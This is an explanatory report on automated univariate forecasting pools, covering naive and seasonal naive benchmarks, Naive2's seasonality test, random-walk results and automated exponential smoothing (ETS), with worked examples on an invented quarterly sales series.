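# Pools of automated univariate forecasting methods and how they are compared

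## What a pool of automated forecasting methods is

A pool of automated forecasting methods is a fixed set of statistical procedures that a computer runs on every time series an organisation has to forecast. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales of one product or a hospital's daily admissions. The methods are univariate, meaning that each one forecasts a series using only that series' past values. A price cut or a cold winter therefore affects a forecast only after it has changed the recorded values. For each series, the organisation then uses one of the forecasts or an average of several.

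The main reason to automate forecasting is the number of forecasts needed. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008), an article on the forecast package for the statistical language R, describes businesses with over a thousand product lines, each needing a new forecast at least monthly. At ten minutes each, a thousand monthly forecasts would take an analyst 2,000 hours a year, which is a full-time job. A smaller firm needs fewer forecasts but may have nobody trained in time series models.

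Hyndman and Khandakar expect an automatic algorithm to determine a suitable model, estimate its parameters and compute the forecasts without human intervention, and to cope with series that have unusual patterns. This report uses "automated" in that sense. People still choose the pool, clean the data, decide how far ahead to forecast and tell the software how many observations make up a season. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a cruder kind of automation, in which a practitioner with many series applies one all-purpose procedure to all of them without looking for the right model for each. This takes little effort, but the forecasts may not be the best available for any particular series.

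### Level, trend and seasonality

To choose a model, the software has to identify the regular patterns in a series. The small quarterly series below shows the main ones. Its numbers are invented and represent thousands of units sold. The later worked examples use them too.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 110 | 117.5 |
| Year 2 | 108 | 130 | 150 | 118 | 126.5 |
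| Year 3 | 116 | 139 | 161 | 127 | 135.75 |
| Year 4 (held out) | 125 | 148 | 172 | 136 | 145.25 |

The level is the centre of the series, or what would remain without trend, seasonality and random noise. A trend is a predictable rise or fall in the level. The textbook chapter *Time series components* warns that an abrupt one-off shift is easy to mistake for a trend, and that only a persistent long-run rise or fall counts as one. An additive trend adds about the same number of units in every period, while a multiplicative trend adds about the same percentage, which is exponential growth if nothing slows it. In the example, the yearly mean rises by 9, 9.25 and 9.5 units, or by 7.7, 7.3 and 7.0 per cent, so an additive trend describes it better.

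Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a cycle of fixed length. The seasonal period, m, is the number of observations in one cycle. It is 4 for this series, 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, and 7 for daily data with a weekly one. Business cycles are not seasonality, because booms and recessions vary in length. Like trend, seasonality can be additive or multiplicative. In the example, third-quarter sales exceed first-quarter sales by 40 units in the first year and by 47 in the fourth. This gap hardly changes relative to the year's mean, and the third quarter is 18 or 19 per cent above that mean every year, so the seasonality is multiplicative.

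Real series are seldom so regular. *Time series components* also examines 1,224 monthly series of demand for medical products in nine regions. In the largest group, the standard deviation was three to four times the mean, many had a trend, and in most regions demand was not seasonal. It is impractical to plot every series and choose a model by eye, and no single assumption about trend and seasonality suits them all. Some series also show autocorrelation, a correlation between current and earlier values, which a method can use even when there is no visible trend or seasonality.

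### Origins, horizons and errors

The forecast origin is the last observation that a forecast may use, and the horizon, h, is the number of steps from the origin to the period being forecast. In the example series, the origin is the fourth quarter of year 3, the twelfth observation, and the horizons run from 1 to 4. The forecaster withholds year 4 from the methods and uses it only to check their forecasts.

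A point forecast is a single number for a future value, and a prediction interval is a range that should contain that value with a stated probability. The usual interval is the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error. For a 95 per cent interval, the multiple is 1.96 if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With a point forecast of 125 and a standard deviation of 3, that interval runs from about 119 to 131. Chatfield notes that a manager who asks for one target figure still risks making too much and paying to store it, or making too little and losing sales. Each 95 per cent interval covers only one date. Over twelve months, the chance that at least one value falls outside its interval is much larger than 5 per cent, and would be about 46 per cent if the months were independent.

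In-sample errors are the gaps between a model's fitted values and the observations used to estimate it. Out-of-sample errors are the gaps between its forecasts and observations not used in the estimation. According to Chatfield, out-of-sample errors are usually larger because errors accumulate as the horizon lengthens, the parameters are only estimates, the model may be wrong, and the process behind the data may change after the forecast origin. For the same reasons, prediction intervals based on the in-sample fit tend to be too narrow. Because series come in different units, their errors need to be scaled before they are averaged. A common solution is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's error by the in-sample error of a naive forecast on the same series.

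### Likelihood, AIC and AICc

In-sample errors can make a model look more accurate than it is, so the software needs another way to choose between a simple model and a complicated one. It could hold back the last part of every series and see which model forecasts it best. Hyndman and Khandakar object that this often leaves too few errors for a reliable conclusion, and the example series has only four held-out quarters. They prefer to score the in-sample fit and add a penalty for complexity.

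The likelihood measures how well a model fits. It is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that maximise the likelihood. When the errors are normal with constant variance, these values also minimise the sum of squared errors.

Akaike's information criterion, AIC, turns the likelihood into a score in which lower is better:

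AIC = −2 log L + 2k

Here L is the maximised likelihood and k is the number of parameters that the software estimated. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises log L by more than 1. In short series this penalty is too mild, and AICc adds a correction, which Soch (2022), in *Corrected Akaike information criterion*, gives as follows, with n the number of observations:

AICc = AIC + (2k² + 2k) / (n − k − 1)

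With six parameters the correction is 16.8 for a series of 12 observations and only 0.7 for a series of 120.

Three simple models of the twelve training values illustrate both scores. The first is a straight line through all the values. The second adds a fixed offset for each quarter of the year, giving an additive trend with additive seasonality. The third fits a separate straight line to the three values for each quarter of the year. All three models have normal errors. The parameter counts include the error variance, and the scores omit constants shared by all three models.

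| Model | k | In-sample mean squared error | AIC | AICc | Mean squared error in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 3 | 223.3 | 70.9 | 73.9 | 280.2 |
| One line plus quarterly offsets | 6 | 0.66 | 6.9 | 23.7 | 3.40 |
| A separate line for each quarter | 9 | 0.04 | −20.1 | 69.9 | 0.58 |

The separate lines have the lowest AIC, but they use nine parameters for twelve observations. The AICc correction therefore adds 90 to their score, and the line with offsets has the lowest AICc. The last column also shows how much larger the error can be out of sample. In year 4, the squared error is 1.25 times its in-sample value for the single line, about 5 times for the line with offsets, and 14 times for the separate lines.

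Even so, the separate lines forecast year 4 best, so selecting by AICc gave the wrong model. The series has almost no noise, and its seasonal swings grow with the level, which fixed offsets cannot reproduce. A multiplicative seasonal pattern would capture that growth with six parameters, so the main problem is that the candidates don't include one. On a noisy series, four slopes estimated from three points each would be unreliable, and the correction in AICc reduces the risk of choosing them.

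AIC and AICc can be compared only between models fitted to the same data. Some methods replace a series with its step-to-step changes before fitting a model, so their likelihoods are calculated from different data. Forecasters therefore use these scores to choose a model within one family of methods, and need other ways to choose between families.

### The members of a pool

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) uses a well-documented pool. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, describe the method as an automated way of weighting several forecasts. It came second in the M4 competition, a 2018 contest over 100,000 series. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, lists the nine forecasting methods in the pool and says they were chosen because they are well known, easy to obtain and can be fitted automatically. All nine are functions in the forecast package.

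| Member | Function | How it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | `naive` | Repeats the last observation |
| Seasonal naive | `snaive` | Repeats the last observation from the same season |
| Random walk with drift | `rwf` | Extends the last observation by the average past change |
| Theta | `thetaf` | Roughly, smooths the level and adds a small linear drift |
| ETS | `ets` | Updates a level, trend and seasonal pattern, with most weight on recent data |
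| Auto-ARIMA | `auto.arima` | Predicts from past values and past errors, often after differencing (taking changes between steps) |
| TBATS | `tbats` | Exponential smoothing with sine and cosine waves for the seasons |
| STL with autoregression | `stlm` | Removes the seasonal pattern by local smoothing, then predicts the rest from its own past values |
| Neural network autoregression | `nnetar` | Feeds past values to a small neural network with one hidden layer |

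The methods range from the naive forecast, which estimates nothing, to `ets` and `auto.arima`, which each search a whole family of models. A single method in the pool can therefore choose among dozens of models. Montero-Manso had `auto.arima` run its slower exhaustive search instead of its faster default search. Some methods cannot fit a series whose values never change, so the pool also needs a rule for failures. When a method fails, FFORMA uses the seasonal naive forecast instead.

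Other packages offer much the same methods under other names. The forecast package also has cubic splines, which fit a smooth curve through the data. Its successor in R, fable, has `ETS`, `ARIMA`, `THETA` and `NNETAR`. It also has `NAIVE`, `SNAIVE` and `RW` with a drift term, which the lecture slides *The forecasters' toolbox* introduce as simple methods. In Python the usual choice is Nixtla's StatsForecast library. It includes `Naive`, `SeasonalNaive`, `RandomWalkWithDrift`, `AutoETS`, `AutoARIMA`, `AutoTheta` and `AutoTBATS`, as well as MSTL, which separates a series into a trend, one or more seasonal patterns and a remainder. It also has methods such as IMAPA for intermittent demand, meaning series with many zeros. Slow-moving products often have such series, and none of the nine FFORMA methods is designed for them.

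### Benchmarks, candidates and combinations

An organisation can use the forecasts from its pool as benchmarks, candidates for selection or members of a combination. A benchmark is a simple forecast that any more complex method must beat to be worth using. The naive methods usually serve as benchmarks, although *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, notes that one of them will sometimes be the best method available.

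Selection means keeping one method's forecast for each series and dropping the others. The argument for selection is that different methods suit different series. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, cite the no-free-lunch theorem, the mathematical result that no method can do well on every problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, and business data are a narrow and fairly regular sample of them, so whether selection improves forecasts on real series has to be tested.

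A combination is an average of several members' forecasts, with equal or unequal weights. FFORMA sets its weights for each series with a model trained on features such as the strength of trend and seasonality. Selection is the special case in which one member has a weight of one and the others have zero, and the R package *FFORMA* lets users switch between the two with a single setting. The package also accepts any pool the user supplies. Its documentation demonstrates this with two deliberately bad methods, one forecasting the series' historical mean and the other always forecasting zero, and warns of large errors. FFORMA's weights are positive and add up to one, so the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool. If both methods forecast too low, as they would on a growing series, any combination of them is also too low.

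## Naive and seasonal naive forecasts as benchmarks

The naive methods are the usual benchmarks in a pool, and each is the best possible forecast for one particular kind of series. A complex method that fails to beat the naive method suited to a series has captured no usable pattern beyond the one already in the naive forecast.

### Formulas, models and intervals

In the formulas below, y(t) is observation number t, T is the forecast origin and F(h) is the forecast for h steps ahead. The random error e(t) has mean zero and standard deviation σ and is independent of the other errors.

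| Forecast | Formula | Implied model | Standard deviation of the forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | F(h) = y(T) | y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t) | σ√h |
| Drift | F(h) = y(T) + h × (y(T) − y(1)) / (T − 1) | y(t) = c + y(t−1) + e(t) | σ√(h × (1 + h / (T − 1))) |
| Seasonal naive | F(h) = y(T + h − m(k + 1)) | y(t) = y(t−m) + e(t) | σ√(k + 1) |

The naive forecast suits a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random error. The drift forecast adds a constant average change, c, estimated as the average of all past changes. Only the first and last observations affect this estimate, because the values in between cancel out. The seasonal naive forecast suits a seasonal random walk, in which each value equals the one from a full cycle earlier plus an error. In its formula, k is 0 for the first m steps ahead, 1 for the next m, and so on. All three are special cases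 of ARIMA models, according to tidyverts' documentation for fable. The naive forecast is also the special case of ETS that puts all the weight on the latest observation.

The intervals follow from the models. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) contains the derivation for the naive forecast. Under a random walk, the value h steps ahead is the last observation plus h future errors:

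y(T+h) = y(T) + e(T+1) + … + e(T+h)

The errors have mean zero, so the expected future value is y(T). They are independent, so their variances add up to hσ² over h steps. The interval therefore widens with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as wide four steps ahead as one step ahead. The estimate of σ is the root mean square of the past step-to-step changes.

The drift method's prediction interval widens faster than the naive method's because the drift c has to be estimated. The error in that estimate is multiplied by the horizon h, which adds h²σ² / (T − 1) to the forecast variance. The seasonal naive interval keeps the same width for a whole seasonal cycle, then widens when the next cycle adds another error.

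### The example series

The forecasts for year 4 below use the fourth quarter of year 3 as their origin. The mean absolute error is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their sign.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 125 | 148 | 172 | 136 | |
| Naive | 127 | 127 | 127 | 127 | 19.25 |
| Drift | 129.5 | 131.9 | 134.4 | 136.8 | 14.75 |
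| Seasonal naive | 116 | 139 | 161 | 127 | 9.50 |
| Seasonal naive with drift | 125.1 | 148.1 | 170.1 | 136.1 | 0.56 |

The naive forecast has neither trend nor season, and it misses the third-quarter peak by 45 units. Seasonal naive has the right shape but is too low by 9, 9, 11 and 9 units, which is one year's growth. The last row adds the average past change from one year to the next, 9.1 units, which removes almost all of the error. Real series are noisier, and the adjustment helps them less. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) describes this adjusted version as a method that enterprise systems have shipped for decades, and Oracle's JD Edwards documentation lists it as forecasting method 2.

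The plain drift forecast performs tolerably here partly by luck. The series starts in a first quarter and ends in a fourth, both low seasons, so the estimated drift of 2.5 units a quarter is close to the true growth of about 2.3. If the data had ended one quarter earlier, at the peak of 161, the estimate would have been 6.1. On seasonal data, the drift estimate is reliable only if the first and last observations fall in the same season.

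The intervals also depend on whether the model fits. The naive method treats the regular seasonal swings as noise, which gives a σ of 22.9. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 82 to 172 for the first quarter of year 4 and from 37 to 217 for the fourth. The seasonal naive method has a σ of 9.2, and its interval is the forecast plus or minus 18 in all four quarters. This is still too wide for such a smooth series, because σ includes the yearly growth.

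Another weakness of seasonal naive is that it copies last year's one-off events along with the seasonal pattern. If one large order had added 30 units to the second quarter of year 3, the forecast for the next second quarter would have been 169, and the error 21 instead of 9. If a series has a stable seasonal pattern, no trend, and independent noise, the error of seasonal naive includes noise from both the year it copies and the year it forecasts, so its standard deviation is 1.41 times that of the noise. Forecasting with the average of the same season over three years would reduce this to 1.15 times.

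The forecaster must also supply the right period. With m set to 3 instead of 4, the seasonal naive forecasts for the example are 139, 161, 127 and 139, and their mean absolute error is 18.75, barely better than the naive forecast's. Many series have more than one candidate period. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in a demand forecasting textbook, gives the case of daily retail sales, which may have both a weekly and a yearly cycle. A forecast for next Wednesday could repeat sales from last Wednesday or from the same time last year, and each choice leaves out one of the cycles. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018) describes an M4 entry that ran each model twice on the hourly series, once with a period of 24 hours and once with a period of 168.

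Seasonal naive is the same as the naive forecast when m is 1, which can happen even when the data are likely to be seasonal. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial data from nine sources, uses a period of 1 for its daily electricity series, although electricity use usually has a weekly cycle. Across all nine sources, the naive forecast's scaled error was still 22 per cent larger than that of seasonal naive. The two forecasts also agree at a horizon of exactly m steps, as they do for the fourth quarter in the example. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for epidemic forecasts, therefore notes that a test of daily forecasts at only a seven-day horizon cannot distinguish naive from seasonal naive with a weekly period.

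### Naive2 and its test for seasonality

The naive forecast takes its level from the latest observation but ignores seasonality, while the seasonal naive forecast takes its level from a year ago. Naive2, a method used in the M forecasting competitions, combines the recent level with a seasonal pattern. It is among the original methods in Bergmeir and Hyndman's R package of M3 forecasts, and M4's overall score, OWA, is calculated relative to it.

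Naive2 first tests whether the series is seasonal. If it is, Naive2 estimates an index for each season by classical multiplicative decomposition, which compares each observation with a moving average one cycle long. It then divides the series by these indices, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies the result by the index of the season being forecast. If the test finds no seasonality, Naive2 is the same as the naive forecast.

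The test uses r(m), the autocorrelation at lag m, which is one full cycle back. *Déjà vu* (2019), which applies the same test in another method, gives its conditions: a period above 1, at least three full cycles of data and a confidence level of 90 per cent. With n observations, the series counts as seasonal if

|r(m)| > 1.645 × √((1 + 2 × (r(1)² + … + r(m−1)²)) / n)

The square root is the approximate standard error of r(m) when the series has no autocorrelation from lag m onwards. With a multiple of 1.645, the test has about a one in ten chance of finding seasonality where there is none.

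The example series has exactly three cycles, the minimum for the test. Its autocorrelation at lag 4 is 0.54, below the threshold of 0.58, so the test misses the seasonal pattern visible in the table. Naive2 therefore forecasts 127 for every quarter, with an error of 19.25. With only twelve observations, the test has little power, and the upward trend also distorts the autocorrelations. When year 4 is included, the autocorrelation rises to 0.60, the threshold falls to 0.48, and the test detects the seasonality.

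Without the test, Naive2 would have forecast 122.3, 144.2, 164.4 and 127 for year 4, with a mean absolute error of 5.8. This is lower than seasonal naive's 9.5 because Naive2 starts from the level of the latest quarter, which includes most of the recent growth. One test result can therefore make Naive2 a demanding benchmark or a very weak one, and this matters most for short seasonal series. M4 also used a period of 1 for its yearly, weekly and daily series, so Naive2 and the naive forecast are identical there. The R package tscv added both the test and the forecast in *tscv 1.0.1*.

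### Random walks and exchange rates

On a true random walk, no method that uses only the past can be expected to beat the naive forecast, because future changes are independent of the past and any forecast other than the last observation adds its own error. By the same argument, seasonal naive is optimal when each value is the one from a cycle earlier plus noise, as *Low-hanging fruit* notes. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), seasonal naive beat Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 on simulated series of this kind at every length.

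Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, simulated a random walk and ran several machine learning methods on it, after differencing the series to give them a fair chance. In a test with a moving origin, the root mean squared error was 0.96 for the naive forecast, 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. The machine learning methods had mostly learned to follow the last value. A second test, on a similar series, used one fixed origin and forecast 60 steps. The naive forecast scored 3.04, the random forest 3.18, ARIMA 6.44 and the neural network 35.22. The most accurate forecast was therefore a flat line, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that practitioners may take such a line for a fault, since the actual values will certainly move.

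Random walks can also reveal flaws in how methods are selected. *EasyResearch* (2026) describes forecasting software for researchers who do not program and tests it on five simulated random walks. Shuffled cross-validation, which mixes past and future observations when splitting the data, selected a machine learning model for each series, and all five models did worse on later data than repeating the last value. When the software instead compared methods from successive forecast origins, it selected the naive forecast for four of the five series.

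Exchange rates are the usual real example of a series for which the naive forecast is hard to beat. If past rates showed that a currency would rise next month, traders would buy it now and push its price up immediately. In an efficient market, today's rate therefore already reflects the information in past rates. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a survey by Rossi of exchange rate models, including ones that use other economic data, which found the random walk without drift to be the hardest benchmark to beat. This argument applies to the rate itself, but the size of its movements is partly predictable, so a forecaster may be able to improve on the naive prediction interval even when no method beats the naive point forecast.

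Many neural network papers nevertheless test long-range forecasts on one exchange-rate dataset, with daily rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. One of them introduced Autoformer, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that separates trend and seasonality inside the network. The paper reports forecasts up to 720 days ahead but does not compare them with a naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues reran Autoformer and added a naive forecast under the same evaluation setup. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

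| Horizon (days) | Naive | Autoformer, rerun | Autoformer, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.323 |
| 192 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.369 |
| 336 | 0.388 | 0.504 | 0.524 |
| 720 | 0.694 | 0.963 | 0.941 |

The naive forecast takes no computing, yet its error is 24 to 41 per cent below the one published for Autoformer, which needed either hours on an ordinary processor or a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

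A later model, FiLM, reportedly beat the naive forecast at 720 days, with a mean absolute error of 0.669 against 0.694. Hewamalage and colleagues ran its published code in five trials, each averaging five random seeds, obtained errors between 0.798 and 0.940, and concluded that the reported win was most likely chance. All eight series cover the same years, so the gaps might be larger or smaller in another period, but these results give no evidence that the networks found a pattern. Researchers were still using the dataset in 2026, when *Bridging High-Resolution Environmental Sensor Observations and Process-State Prediction* included it among five public benchmarks and described it as a long-term trend and a random walk.

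The naive forecast is also hard to beat on series that are only roughly random walks, particularly at some horizons. *4Cast Lab* (2026), on another forecasting program, reports tests that used the random walk as the benchmark for about nine series in ten. At a horizon of 12, the model selected by cross-validation had a lower error than the benchmark in 36 per cent of the series. The improvement was statistically significant in only 8 per cent, and the selected model was significantly worse in 17 per cent.

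On trending series, the naive forecast becomes less competitive as the horizon lengthens. Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, forecast the prices of used phones and laptops in Poland. One to seven days ahead, all the models had errors near 0.72 per cent, and naive was competitive. A year ahead, the neural network N-BEATS had an error of 8.51 per cent, against 14.94 per cent for the best statistical method. The models performed similarly at short horizons partly because the researchers had smoothed the prices with a 30-day moving average, which hardly changes from one day to the next.

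### Choosing which naive forecast to beat

Almost any competent model looks good on seasonal data when the benchmark is non-seasonal. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of Informer, a transformer model for long forecasts whose paper won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021. The paper compared Informer with an ARIMA model that had no seasonal terms, on hourly data with obvious daily cycles. For forecasts 720 hours ahead on a dataset of electricity transformer temperatures, Informer's mean squared error was 0.269 and the ARIMA model's was 0.659. When Hewamalage and colleagues added daily and yearly cycles to ARIMA, its error fell to 0.140. They recommend seasonal naive as the minimum benchmark for any clearly seasonal series.

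Whether a model beats the baseline can depend heavily on which baseline is used, even among sensible ones. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 study of the public forecast hubs for COVID-19 and influenza, compared ten kinds of baseline model. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, depending on the baseline. Some choices of baseline also changed how the models ranked. No baseline met all of the study's criteria, and those with well-calibrated prediction intervals were not necessarily accurate.

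The seasonal naive forecast is not always a stricter benchmark than the plain naive forecast. *SpatialEpiBench* found the seasonal version competitive with the plain one on one influenza dataset and slightly better on data for the respiratory virus RSV, but worse on COVID-19 cases and on a dataset of deaths. A safe procedure is to run both on every series and compare a complex method with whichever did better on data before the test period.

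Even "the last value" can be ambiguous. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), from the Bank of Canada, deals with series that are averages of more frequent data, such as monthly means of daily prices. If the daily price is a random walk, the best forecast of next month's mean is the last daily price, because last month's mean reflects, on average, prices from the middle of the month. The theoretical gain from using the daily value is as much as 45 per cent, so a model can beat the conventional naive forecast just by using more recent data. For economic growth, the standard benchmark carries forward the latest growth rate of GDP, according to *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025). This assumes that GDP keeps growing at the same rate, whereas a naive forecast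 of the level of GDP assumes no growth.

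## Automated exponential smoothing (ETS)

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from a weighted average of its past values that gives recent values the most weight. It lies between the naive forecast, which uses only the last value, and the historical mean, which weights all values equally. ETS automates the choice among many versions of exponential smoothing. The letters stand for error, trend and seasonality, the components that distinguish the versions.

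### Smoothing the level

Simple exponential smoothing tracks one quantity, the level l(t). Each new observation pulls the level part of the way towards itself:

l(t) = α × y(t) + (1 − α) × l(t−1)

The smoothing weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.3 and the level is 100. An observation of 110 raises the level to 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103, and a following observation of 104 raises it to 0.3 × 104 + 0.7 × 103 = 103.3. The forecast is 103.3 at every horizon, because the method has no trend or season to add. In full, the level is 0.30 × 104 + 0.21 × 110 + 0.49 × 100. Each new observation multiplies all earlier weights by 0.7, so after ten observations the starting level has a weight of less than 3 per cent.

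The same update can be written in error-correction form as l(t) = l(t−1) + α × e(t), where e(t) is the observation minus the forecast made one step earlier. In the example, the errors are 10 and 1, and they raise the level by 3 and 0.3. With α = 1 the forecast is the naive one, and with α = 0 the level never changes. A small α averages out noise but makes the level react slowly to real change. If sales jump permanently, a level with α = 0.3 moves 30 per cent of the way to the new value after one observation, 66 per cent after three and 83 per cent after five.

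### Trend and damped trend

Holt's linear method adds a growth term, b(t), which it also updates at every step. The forecast for h steps ahead is l(T) + h × b(T). Growth of 2 units per step therefore adds 24 units after 12 steps and 48 after 24, and the forecast keeps rising at that rate indefinitely. According to *7.2 Trend methods*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, such forecasts tend to be too high, especially at long horizons.

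The damped trend method shrinks the growth at each step by a factor φ between 0 and 1:

F(h) = l(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b(T)

With a slope of 2 and φ = 0.9, the forecast rises by 1.8 units in the first step, 1.62 in the second and 1.46 in the third. The total increase is 12.9 units after 12 steps and 16.6 after 24. It approaches a limit of 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, so the forecast gradually flattens. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ as a measure of how persistent the linear trend is, using a statistical model in which the trend's coefficients vary at random.

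Total growth is limited to φ / (1 − φ) times the slope, so small differences in φ matter a lot. The limit is 4 times the slope at φ = 0.8 and 49 times at φ = 0.98, the lowest and highest values of φ that R's `ets` function allows by default.

### Seasonality and the Holt-Winters recursions

Holt-Winters methods add a seasonal term, s(t), for each position in the cycle. In the additive version, Hyndman and Khandakar give the recursions as follows:

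- Level: l(t) = α × (y(t) − s(t−m)) + (1 − α) × (l(t−1) + b(t−1))
- Growth: b(t) = β′ × (l(t) − l(t−1)) + (1 − β′) × b(t−1)
- Seasonal: s(t) = γ × (y(t) − l(t−1) − b(t−1)) + (1 − γ) × s(t−m)
- Forecast: F(h) = l(T) + h × b(T) + the latest seasonal term for that season

Each equation takes a weighted average of new information and the old estimate. The level equation uses the seasonally adjusted observation, the growth equation uses the latest change in level, and the seasonal equation uses the observation minus the level predicted from earlier data. Some textbooks subtract the new level instead, which changes the value of γ but not the forecasts.

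In the example series of quarterly sales, the level at the end of year 3 is 139.2 and growth is 2.3 units a quarter. Subtracting each quarter's level from its sales in year 3 gives seasonal terms of −16.3, 4.4, 24.1 and −12.2. The multiplicative version divides sales by the level instead, which gives factors of 0.877, 1.033, 1.176 and 0.912. The table uses these hand-calculated values, not estimates from software.

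| Forecast for year 4 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 125 | 148 | 172 | 136 | |
| Additive season, no trend | 122.9 | 143.6 | 163.3 | 127.0 | 6.05 |
| Additive season, trend damped by 0.9 | 125.0 | 147.5 | 168.9 | 134.1 | 1.37 |
| Additive season, additive trend | 125.2 | 148.2 | 170.2 | 136.2 | 0.60 |
| Multiplicative season, additive trend | 124.1 | 148.5 | 171.8 | 135.4 | 0.56 |

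Damping reduces accuracy here because growth continued at the same pace. The forecast with multiplicative seasonality comes within 0.2 units of the third-quarter peak, compared with an error of 1.8 units for the forecast with additive seasonality.

If first-quarter sales had been 135.2, 10 units above the additive forecast, each component would change by a fixed share of that error. With α = 0.3, β′ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the level would be 144.5 instead of 141.5, the growth term would rise from 2.3 to 2.6, and the first-quarter seasonal term would rise from −16.3 to −15.3.

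### The thirty models

Hyndman and Khandakar classify the methods by trend and seasonality. The trend may be absent (N), additive (A), additive damped (Ad), multiplicative (M) or multiplicative damped (Md), and the seasonality may be absent, additive or multiplicative. This gives fifteen methods, several of which have older names.

| Trend | No season (N) | Additive season (A) | Multiplicative season (M) |
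|---|---|---|---|
| None (N) | N,N: simple exponential smoothing | N,A | N,M |
| Additive (A) | A,N: Holt's linear method | A,A: additive Holt-Winters | A,M: multiplicative Holt-Winters |
| Additive damped (Ad) | Ad,N: damped trend | Ad,A | Ad,M |
| Multiplicative (M) | M,N | M,A | M,M |
| Multiplicative damped (Md) | Md,N | Md,A | Md,M |

Each of the 15 methods can have additive or multiplicative errors, which makes 30 models. The first letter of a model's name gives the error type, so ETS(M,A,N) is Holt's linear method with multiplicative errors.

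### Additive and multiplicative errors

The recursions produce only point forecasts. To obtain prediction intervals and a likelihood, statisticians add an assumption about the random errors. The resulting state space models describe each observation in terms of unobserved states (here the level, growth and seasonal terms) that change over time. Gardner's research review *exponential smoothing* ranks them as the most important theoretical advance since an earlier review in 1985.

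In its additive form, the model for simple exponential smoothing has two equations:

y(t) = l(t−1) + e(t)
l(t) = l(t−1) + α × e(t)

The errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The same error appears in both equations, so once the starting level and α are known, the data determine every later level exactly. Another name for the error is the innovation, hence "innovations state space model". In the multiplicative form, e(t) is a relative error:

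y(t) = l(t−1) × (1 + e(t))
l(t) = l(t−1) × (1 + α × e(t))

OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* notes that the additive-error and multiplicative-error forms give identical point forecasts if their smoothing parameters are the same. An observation of 110 against a level of 100 is an error of 10 units in the additive form and 0.1 in the multiplicative form, and with α = 0.3 both forms update the level to 103. Point forecasts are then calculated by setting all future errors to zero. In practice, the software estimates the parameters separately for each form, so the fitted models can still give slightly different forecasts.

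The intervals differ because the additive form has errors of constant size in units, while the multiplicative form has errors of constant size in per cent. For a forecast of 103.3, the 95 per cent interval one step ahead is plus or minus 9.8 in the additive form with σ = 5 units, and plus or minus 10.1 in the multiplicative form with σ = 5 per cent. If the level doubles, the multiplicative interval becomes twice as wide and the additive interval keeps its width.

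The interval also depends on the horizon. For simple exponential smoothing with additive errors, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is σ² × (1 + (h − 1) × α²). At α = 1, this equals hσ², the variance for the naive forecast. At α = 0.3, the standard deviation 12 steps ahead is 1.41σ, compared with 3.46σ for the naive forecast.

Some of the multiplicative models have no simple formula for the variance. For these, the software can simulate thousands of possible futures from the last estimated states and take percentiles at each horizon. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that the simulation also estimates the whole distribution of future values, which inventory planners need because their expected costs depend on all of it.

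### Likelihood and selection

The software has to estimate the smoothing parameters and the starting values of the level, growth and seasonal terms. Hyndman and Khandakar choose the values that minimise

L* = n × log(Σ e(t)²) + 2 × Σ log|r(t)|

This is minus twice the log-likelihood, leaving out constants. The term r(t) is 1 for additive errors and the one-step forecast for multiplicative errors. A single pass through the recursions produces every e(t), so the calculation is fast. The second sum puts relative and absolute errors on the same scale. In the example above, the additive errors of 10 and 1 give L* = 2 × log(101) = 9.23. The relative errors, 0.1 and 0.0097, give 9.29 with the second sum included. Additive errors fit slightly better, though two observations are too few to settle the choice.

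Older implementations set the starting values by a rule of thumb. Hyndman and Khandakar estimate them together with the smoothing parameters and report that this often makes the forecasts substantially better.

Hyndman, Koehler, Snyder and Grose introduced the selection procedure in 2002, and tested a restricted set of models on data from two forecasting competitions. In Hyndman and Khandakar's version it has four steps:

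1. Fit every model that suits the series, optimising its smoothing parameters and starting values.
2. Keep the model with the lowest AIC.
3. Produce point forecasts from that model for as many steps as needed.
4. Obtain prediction intervals from a formula or by simulation.

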